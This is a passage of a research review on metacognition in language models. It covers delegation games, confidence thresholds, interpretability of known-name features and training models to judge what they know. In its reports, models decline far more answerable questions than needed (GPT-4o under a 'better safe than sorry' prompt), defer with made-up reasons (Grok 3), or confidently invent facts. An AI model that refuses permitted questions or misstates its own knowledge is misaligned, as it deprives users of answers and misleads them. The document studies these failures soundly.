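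An animal might also decline by default when no answer attracts it. To rule this out, researchers can make it choose whether to decline before the test appears, so that declining doesn't compete with any answer. Macaques and apes still chose well. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys is unclear. They add that people may use outside cues to judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of cues doesn't rule out metacognition.

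### Answer or delegate

Ackerman (2025) adapted these tests for 17 language models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ackerman presented the paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Each model first answered every question to establish which ones it knew. It then played the Delegate Game with a simulated teammate. The prompt showed 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers, but only showed whether the teammate's answers had been right, not the model's. For each new question, the model could answer or pass it to the teammate, and the goal was to maximize the number the team got right. The best strategy is to delegate whenever the teammate is more likely than the model to be right.

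The questions came from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require scientific reasoning, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, to separate the effect of the subject matter from that of the format. The questions were hard for the models, which on average got 48% of the multiple-choice questions and 23% of the short-answer ones right.

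As with the monkeys, a model might delegate questions simply because they look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for surface features of each question, including topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, how difficult people had rated it. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

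The main measure was the partial correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in the first test, controlling for the surface features. Many models scored significantly above zero, and newer ones tended to do better. But the highest score by any model on any of the four sets was 0.3, so even in that case, whether the model had been right accounted for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in its choices.

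This measure is strict, because delegating a question can be reasonable even when the model had guessed it correctly. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured their entropy, which is how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options in the first test. Entropy is zero if one option gets all the probability and highest if every option gets the same. Its partial correlation with the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5, which means it explained about 25% of the remaining variation.

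Surface features of a question were often at least as good as a model's own uncertainty at predicting whether the model would delegate it. Some of these features were misleading. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on them. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy in the first test.

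Ackerman had added the teammate partly to discourage this. In a simpler version without one, models could pass or answer, gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer, as in the shekel experiment with students. The results were similar, but the models' choices more closely followed their estimates of what people would know. Another version tested whether possible answers were competing with the option to delegate, as they might in an animal. The model had to choose whether to delegate before it was asked for an answer. The relation between uncertainty and delegation weakened but generally remained.

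These controls cover how hard a question looks, but not whether other models also fail it. A model's uncertainty could therefore predict its choices only because some questions are hard for models in general, the same problem that complicated the results on P(IK). Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for information specific to each model in yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models and found no significant evidence of it in any subject. An apparent exception in maths arose because reasoning models had tried to solve the problems when asked how confident they were. The study tested stated confidence, so its result doesn't directly contradict Ackerman's, but the Delegate Game hasn't ruled out shared difficulty as an explanation.

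Ackerman also tested whether models know which answer they would give. In the Second Chance Game, a model saw a question again and was told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. A model that could predict its own answer would avoid repeating it. Many models changed their answers more often than when they were told that their response had been lost, but the increase was at most half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an increase on both multiple-choice sets that Ackerman couldn't explain by some other strategy, such as answering more randomly. Some models that did well at delegating did badly in this game, so the two skills may be separate.

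### Facts against reasoning

An interim report on these experiments, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, seemed to show that models were worse at judging whether they knew a fact than whether they could solve a reasoning problem. A model passed the test if it was more accurate on the questions it chose to answer than on the full set. Eight of 11 models passed on GPQA, which requires reasoning, but only two passed on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. This was surprising, because people seem to know at a glance whether they know a fact, but may have to start working on a reasoning problem before they can tell whether they can solve it.

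Swapping the formats showed that much of the gap came from the format. Several models that had failed on short factual answers succeeded when the same questions came with answer options, and most did worse on the science questions without options. One reason is that models often changed their answers between the first test and the game. An uncertain model that guesses again has at least a 25% chance of being right with four options, but almost none if it must produce a name or date. Some models also delegated far too many questions or far too few. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Haiku delegated too many and GPT-4o too few.

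When the interim report instead measured how well each choice matched whether the model had been right in the first test, the differences between the four sets became less apparent. The full paper, which tested more models, found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. If there were no real difference, one as large as that observed would still arise by chance about a third of the time. This doesn't prove that the two are equal. Ackerman based the comparison with people on introspection and did not have people play the game, so that comparison is untested.

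### Good confidence with a bad threshold

A model's confidence can be an excellent guide to which of its answers are right, and the model can still decline too many or too few questions. Suppose a model would get six of ten questions right. Its confidence is 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 on those six, and 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20 on the four it would get wrong. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, the highest possible score. The model can pass any question to a teammate who is right half the time. The table shows how many questions the two would get right on average if the model answers only when its confidence is above a given threshold.

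| Threshold | Model answers | Teammate answers | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2 | 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 |

With a threshold of 0.82, the team does no better than if the model had answered every question itself, even though the model's monitoring is perfect. The fault lies in the model's control, and a score that counts only right answers can't distinguish poor control from poor monitoring.

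In the Delegate Game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore both members working alone. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's models tended to delegate too little, and xAI's Grok 3 too much. Grok 3 once passed on a question about a video game, saying that its teammate might have specific knowledge, although the teammate had answered only 5 of 50 earlier questions correctly. It then added the answer it would have given, which was the same as its answer in the first test. Ackerman suspects that post-training gives models such habits.

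The threshold also depends on the instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline. The second prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o, which had answered too readily in Ackerman's game, declined 56.6% of the questions, while Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%.

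GPT-4o's probabilities were very good at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. Yet when it declined more than half of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had kept its original answers and declined the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about, an AUROC of 0.90 would guarantee that at least 81% of the remaining answers were right. Changed answers may explain some of the shortfall, but GPT-4o still preferred the same option out of four on 82% of questions. It also applied its confidence threshold loosely. It was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, and each 10-point drop in confidence made it only about 12 points more likely to decline.

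Confidence was still the best predictor of which questions GPT-4o declined, much better than question difficulty or subject. To test whether confidence causes the choice, the researchers changed the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed these states towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. But they had found the direction of the push by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with cases where it didn't. The push may therefore have changed the model's preference for declining directly, as well as its confidence.

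Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt doesn't always work. When the researchers told Gemma to answer only above a certain confidence, using the wording they had used for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases they tried, 13 made it decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Developers can also try to change a model's own threshold by training it to say "I don't know".

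### Using confidence to decide when to try again

Declining is only one way to act on low confidence. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, used a model's confidence to decide whether it should attempt a problem again. They asked nine models to rate their chances of solving each of 100 problems before attempting it, and their confidence in the answer afterwards. They call the first rating a feeling of knowing and the second a judgment of learning, although the latter term usually refers to a prediction of later memory, and the second rating measures retrospective confidence.

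Higher confidence ratings generally accompanied more correct answers, but models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. Anthropic's models often reasoned less on problems they rated with high confidence, while several open models reasoned more. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail to act on what they know about themselves. That interpretation isn't certain, because extra reasoning doesn't help with a problem the model can't solve, and people also search their memories for longer when they feel that they know the answer.

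The researchers then wrote a program to make these decisions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine whose ratings passed all their tests of discrimination and calibration. It works as follows:

1. The model rates its chances without trying to solve the problem.
2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier, trained on the 100 earlier problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer.
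4. If it doesn't, the model tries a different method, seeing its earlier answers, ratings and reasons but not its earlier working. It can make up to four attempts.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model compares their reasoning and picks one, without seeing the ratings.

One question was about the modern Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Sonnet rated its chances of answering correctly at 0.30 and its first answer, Nghe An, at 0.18. The program kept prompting Sonnet for new answers, and it gave Nam Dinh, Ninh Binh and Thai Binh. The final comparison picked Nam Dinh, the correct answer. A majority vote would have tied because each of the four answers appeared once.

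The table compares this program with other ways of spending more computation on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Criticise and revise the answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Force longer reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, a scoring model picks | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
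| Four attempts, a language model picks | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retry according to confidence | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Retrying according to confidence gave the best accuracy, at a little over half the cost of the next best method. But the program differs from the others in cost, in how it retries and in how it picks an answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. Only one comparison kept the number of attempts exactly equal. It replaced the confidence rule with random retries on 100 problems. Accuracy was 47.0% with the confidence rule, 45.7% with random retries and 44.0% with a single attempt. With so few problems, the 47.0% figure was uncertain by about ten points either way. The program as a whole clearly helped on the full set, but there is little evidence that its use of confidence was the reason.

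The gains did come on the problems where the program used its extra attempts. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet had low confidence in its first answer, and from 36% to 55% where it had medium confidence.

Confidence was much less useful for choosing between attempts at the same problem. Sonnet's ratings typically varied by only 0.048 (the median standard deviation) between attempts at one problem, compared with 0.270 across problems. In the test on 100 problems, picking the most confident of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as making one attempt. The program also didn't help when Sonnet was confident from the start. A third of those first answers were wrong, but their high ratings made the program unlikely to ask for another attempt, and accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

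## What inside a model signals that it knows something

Researchers can inspect and change the calculations that lead a model to decline a question or give its answer a 30% chance of being correct. They can alter one step, run the model again on the same question and see whether its reply changes, which psychologists can't do with a student's feeling of knowing. These experiments can test what a model's judgment depends on as well as how accurate it is.

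### Reading and changing hidden states

A language model processes text in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. The layer updates these numbers using their current values and information from earlier tokens, which it gathers through a step called attention. A token's hidden state therefore depends only on the text up to and including that token.

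If a probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer will be right, those states contain information about the answer's correctness, but the model may not use it.

Researchers can also look for patterns without deciding in advance what they are looking for. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each hidden state *h* into a few recurring patterns:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

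Each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both inaccuracy and the number of active features, so almost all the *a*s are zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and label it, for example, "unfamiliar name". The label is their interpretation and may be wrong or too broad.

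Researchers can test what a feature does by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the hidden state as the model runs. Another method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another. For example, a model may say "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport but not when asked about a stranger's. If copying one hidden state from the Jordan run makes it say "basketball" about the stranger, that state contained enough information to produce the answer. Researchers can also overwrite a state with an average from many questions. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something in that state.

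### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

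They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds and picked the top ones. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one was active on Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

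The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Without any changes, the model declined some. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with the known-name feature strengthened, it made up an answer.

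These changes were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so they show what the features can do at an unnatural strength. The researchers also changed the model's parameters so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name feature. The model then declined to answer much less often, which is better evidence that it normally uses this feature. Effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

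The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. When the model completes a statement about a player, its later layers use attention to extract facts from the hidden state at the end of the player's name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known names, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

Ferrando and colleagues had found both features using the base model, yet the features changed how often the chat model declined. This suggests that post-training taught the model to decline in response to an existing signal, and didn't have to create a way to recognise names. Steering had less effect when the model was asked whether it was sure it knew a name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

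Besides name recognition, the researchers found another relevant signal in a small Gemma chat model. Before the model began to answer, one feature distinguished questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about things that are unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

### Declining by default

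Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how recognition is connected to declining to answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or suppressed which others on a given prompt. They tested the resulting explanations by altering the real model.

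Without the chat format, Claude completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but such sentences usually end with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format itself activates these features, so Claude seems to decline by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that tendency. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball".

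When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

This account also explains how Claude can hallucinate about someone it recognises. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, it declined. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the Karpathy error happens like this:

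1. Karpathy's name activates several known-name and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's does.
2. These features suppress the ones for unfamiliar names and for "can't answer".
3. With the tendency to decline suppressed, Claude has to give a title. It knows that Karpathy works on deep learning, so it gives a famous deep-learning paper.

Claude's decision to answer should have depended on whether it could name one of Karpathy's papers, but the features responded to whether it knew of him. Weakening the known-answer and known-name features enough made Claude decline the question about Karpathy. Strengthening the known-answer features made it hallucinate about Batson.

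Some of the tests failed. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although a similar change had worked on a basketball player in Gemma. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The Karpathy example therefore shows one way hallucinations can arise, but not how often this happens.

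### Recognition without reliable knowledge

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and factual knowledge separately in four models from the Polish Bielik family. The test used famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Brzezinka measured how concentrated a model's internal activity was in a few units before it began its answer. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model, and from real but obscure ones equally well.

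The models' descriptions of the 42 famous athletes were much less reliable. The strict standard in the table required all five answers to be correct and rejected some answers only because they were cut short. The lenient standard allowed harmless omissions.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Athletes described correctly, strict | Athletes described correctly, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
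| 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model recognised the famous athletes, but it usually added false details, such as titles they had never won. Within this group, none of the internal measures consistently separated right answers from wrong ones.

The models also declined to answer only two of 2,520 questions about athletes, although two-thirds of them were about obscure or invented people. A model can have a strong recognition signal and hardly ever act on it. This fits the evidence from Gemma and Claude that whether a model declines depends on how post-training teaches it to use the signal.

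Brzezinka chose which names counted as famous and did not first test what each model knew about them. The signal may therefore reflect how widely known a name is. Another model could judge that just as well, so the signal isn't evidence of privileged access.

### How far this resembles familiarity in people

Psychologists who favour the familiarity account would expect the Karpathy error. A familiar name seems to affect Claude much as priming with a question's words affected people. The features Ferrando and colleagues found also fit this account, because the name came before the requested fact in the statements used to find them. The hidden state at the name couldn't depend on which fact was requested, so it could only reflect something about the name.

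The known-name feature may reflect how many facts a name brings up rather than how familiar the name is. On Koriat's account, the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, and a known name may bring up more facts as well as being more familiar. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known when the model could produce facts about it. Later layers extract those facts from the hidden state at the name, so some of them may already be there when the feature becomes active. Koriat's account also allows false details to produce a feeling of knowing, so familiarity isn't the only possible explanation for why Brzezinka's smallest model recognised athletes it couldn't describe reliably.

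None of these studies tried an experiment closer to priming, which would add an invented name to a model's training text many times, with no facts about the person. If the known-name features then responded to the name and the model stopped declining to answer questions about the person, familiarity alone would be enough to cause both changes.

Familiarity is thought to produce a feeling of knowing in people, but in Claude it removes a tendency to decline that comes from post-training and has no obvious human counterpart. Without the chat format, Claude simply guessed. Similar errors also don't show that the processes are similar, since a program that answered whenever it found a name on a list of famous people would make the Karpathy error too. Psychologists infer the human process from people's judgments and response times, so they have no comparable record of its internal steps to compare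 with the model's.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether they can answer a question, using a method inspired by Koriat's account. They found that the signal for this judgment peaks about two-thirds of the way through the layers, later than the signal for stored facts. They are similarly cautious, and do not treat this result as proof of a separate, human-like mechanism.

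### When a model works out its confidence

When a model is asked how confident it is in an answer it has given, it could work this out then by going back over the question and answer, or it could already have an estimate from when it finished answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then instructions for rating confidence. It ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

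The hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions, because they come later. If changing that state changes the rating, the model had information about its confidence before anyone asked for it. The table lists the main interventions. The last three used a shorter set of instructions.

| Intervention | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Steer the line break towards high or low confidence | Raised or lowered it |
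| Replace the answer's tokens with averages | Dropped it to the lowest category |
| Do the same, but restore the original state at the line break | Partly restored it |
| Overwrite the line break with an average | Partly disrupted it |
| Copy in the line break from a question with a different rating | Moved it towards that question's rating |
| Block attention from the final colon to the question and answer | Changed about 10% of ratings, as in a control test |
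| Block attention from the final colon to the line break | Changed up to about 21% |
| Block attention from the line break to the answer | Changed about 20% |

When the hidden state at the line break was copied from one question to another, high ratings fell if the state came from a low-rated question, and low ratings rose if it came from a high-rated one. If the state contained only the content of the answer, copying it should have disrupted the ratings in the same way whatever the other question's rating was. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect, although a probe could find information about confidence there.

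Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model estimates its confidence as it finishes the answer, stores the estimate at the line break and retrieves it when asked. The evidence that an estimate exists before the request is strong, but there is less evidence that the model depends on this one copy, because most ratings survived when the researchers blocked the path from the line break to the final colon. With the longer instructions, blocking that path had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The researchers call storage the main route but not the only one.

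They found the same pattern with maths and exam questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Results were similar in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, except that overwriting the line break had little effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning contained other copies of the information.

### What the stored estimate represents

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the estimate as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, rather than a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while six measures of token probability together explained only 10%. Steering the token just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first word, did not affect the ratings.

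Drawing on more information did not make the ratings more accurate. They separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. Some of that information may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well a model's confidence predicts its later choice to stand by an answer with how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, confidence ratings in words predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities usually predicted the choice about as well as they predicted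 correctness, or less well.

The same gap could appear if the ratings only estimated correctness and the model declined whenever its rating was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would decline, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. In two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer already reflected this later choice, before the prompt mentioned that declining was possible. The stored signal may therefore reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer more than an estimate of the answer's accuracy.

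A model's hidden state at the line break seems to contain some information about what the model knows. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports that this hidden state helped predict whether a model would detect its own error, even after accounting for stated confidence. The hidden state also predicted which errors the model could correct, which neither stated confidence nor token probabilities did.

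Overconfidence may arise partly when the model turns its estimate into a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 3 billion parameters and found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push confidence ratings up at the last token before the number. Steering to counteract these components cut the expected calibration error on PopQA's factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.020 in the other, at the best steering strengths tried. Brier scores also improved. But lowering every rating could have produced both gains, so they aren't evidence that the ratings became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

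## Training a feeling of knowing that keeps up with new facts

Developers often teach a finished model new facts by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model's judgment of which questions it can answer should then change too, but ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure this. Fu and colleagues tested whether that judgment changes and designed a training method to keep it consistent with what the model knows. They take the term "feeling of knowing" from Hart and their motivation from Koriat's account, in which people infer what they know from whatever comes to mind. If a model also relies on such cues, fine-tuning could change what it knows without changing how it interprets the cues.

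### Illusions and omissions

Before the model answers a question, Fu and colleagues ask it whether it can answer correctly, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. The score is

*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, *J* is 0.75. Like P(IK), *J* is a prospective judgment, but it comes from the model's ordinary output, without an added component.

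A score above 0.5 counts as "yes". An illusion is a "yes" followed by a wrong answer, and an omission is a "no" on a question the model would have answered correctly. The illusion rate is the share of "yes" judgments among the questions the model gets wrong, and the omission rate is the share of "no" judgments among those it gets right. A model that always says "yes" has an illusion rate of 100% and an omission rate of zero.

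### What learning new facts does to the judgment

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and answers. They then trained the updated models on the feeling-of-knowing judgment, using labels that showed whether each model now answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after facts | AUROC before | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
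| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Learning facts raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered the AUROC of the judgment in six. The largest loss was 0.220, in Qwen2.5-3B, which ended barely better than guessing. The other losses were between 0.016 and 0.042, and the two smallest models had been close to guessing from the start. In a separate set of runs, the AUROC of the 7-billion-parameter model fell much more than it had before, from 0.735 to 0.592, while that of the 14-billion-parameter model again rose slightly. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly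 consistent, but its size depends heavily on the details of training.

The direction of the errors varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B became underconfident, with its omission rate rising from 20% to 39% and its illusion rate falling from 51% to 36%. Qwen2.5-32B became more overconfident, and its illusion rate rose from 62% to 73%. Both rates rose for Qwen2.5-3B.

Training the judgment after the facts raised the AUROC above its original level in every model in the table. It did not help two older Llama 2 models, whose AUROC stayed at 0.500 although their answers had improved.

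### Where the judgment forms

Fu and colleagues found with causal tracing that the signal for this judgment peaks about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They disrupted the judgment by corrupting the words that named the question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time and measured how much of the judgment returned. The peak was in about the same place in Qwen2.5 models of all sizes. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed the method, had located stored facts in layers about a third of the way through GPT models.

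In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was the 20th or 21st of 28 under six versions of the prompt, including one that replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers, though this test used only 40 examples. Fine-tuning showed a similar division, with training on facts mostly changing the early and middle layers and training on the judgment mostly changing the late ones. This suggests that the judgment falls behind because new facts change the information that reaches the late layers without training those layers to interpret it differently.

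However, late layers prepare a model's next word for any question, so we would expect a late peak for any yes-or-no reply. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal also appeared when the judgment was wrong. The tracing shows roughly where the model produces its "yes" or "no", but not that these layers check what the model knows.

### Three stages of training

Fu and colleagues add two adapters (small sets of parameters) to the model, one for facts and one for the judgment. They train these in three stages, which we illustrate with one of their examples, the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.

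In the first stage, the model learns facts from corrections to its own answers. It writes that the book is a nineteenth-century novel and that it thinks the author was Charlotte Brontë, because she wrote English classics. A program replaces "Charlotte Brontë" with "Jane Austen" and trains the model only on the two new words, leaving the rest of the answer as the model wrote it. The researchers do this to teach the fact while changing the model as little as possible. They use 32 sampled answers to each question and save copies of the facts adapter during training.

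The second stage trains the judgment on all the saved copies. If the early copies still answer "Brontë" and the later ones answer "Austen", the label for this question is "no" for the early copies and "yes" for the later ones. The penalty for wrong predictions is the same as in P(IK) training, averaged over every question and copy. Because a question's label can change from copy to copy, the adapter cannot fit the labels by always giving that question the same score, so it has to respond to something in the model's current state.

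The third stage uses reinforcement learning to connect the judgment to the reply. The model writes brief reasoning, says "yes" or "no", and then either answers or explains why it can't. If it can answer the question about *Pride and Prejudice*, it gains 2 points for saying "yes" and naming Austen, loses 1.5 for saying "yes" and naming someone else, and loses 1 for saying "no". On a question beyond its knowledge, it gains 0.5 for a "no" with a valid explanation and loses 2 for a "yes" with a wrong answer. It also receives small rewards for following the format and a small penalty for long reasoning.

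Let *p* be the chance that the model can answer, and assume that it answers correctly exactly when it can. With these rewards, saying "yes" earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 on average, and saying "no" with a valid explanation earns 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*. Saying "yes" is better when *p* is above about 0.45, so this reward does not make the model especially cautious.

### Results on questions outside the update

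The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, with 5,000 TriviaQA questions for the update and 1,000 others held out for testing. The table gives the results on the held-out questions. EliCal is an existing method that trains a model to express its confidence.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.519 | – | – |
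| New method, first stage | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| First two stages | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| All three stages | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |
| Original with EliCal | 62.2% | 0.810 | – | – |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model judged it could answer almost every question, and its accuracy on the held-out questions fell by more than 12 points. The full method avoided both problems. The model's judgment of what it could answer improved mostly in the second stage.

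The drop to 0.519 probably overstates the usual damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Three more runs with somewhat different settings gave an average AUROC of 0.627. The full method was more consistent, averaging 0.811 when the researchers repeated the third stage three times. Accuracy in those runs averaged 68.0%, so the apparent gain over the original model's 67.2% may be due to chance.

EliCal did just as well as the new method on a model that had not been updated, although it lowered the accuracy of the answers. The new method is therefore useful mainly after an update, and even there the comparison with EliCal is not entirely fair. EliCal had an AUROC of only 0.618 when applied after the first stage, but Fu and colleagues had trained this version only briefly. Their main comparison also omits the simple approach of updating the facts and then training the judgment once, which had worked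 well in all seven models. They argue that this approach leaves too few "no" examples because the updated model can answer most of the training questions.

Fu and colleagues also divided the 5,000 questions into three batches and updated the model on each in turn. After each update, the model answered more than 93% of the new batch correctly. A judgment retrained after every update kept an AUROC of about 0.80. When the judgment was trained only after the first update, its AUROC fell to 0.754 by the third, and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%. The model's accuracy on the held-out questions was 65.9%, 64.4% and 66.1% after the three updates, always below the original model's. They did not test whether the model still remembered the first batch after learning the third.

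The benefit was also smaller when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The AUROC was 0.647, compared with 0.629 for the original model and 0.585 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training on a measure from psychology

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, also trained models to judge whether they know an answer, but took their measure of success from psychology. They put each question to a model in two separate conversations. The model answered the question in one, and in the other said only "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer.

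Simply counting how often the two agree can mislead. A model that is right 90% of the time can reach 90% agreement by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore use a version of the *d* from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of "yes" when right) − *z*(share of "yes" when wrong).

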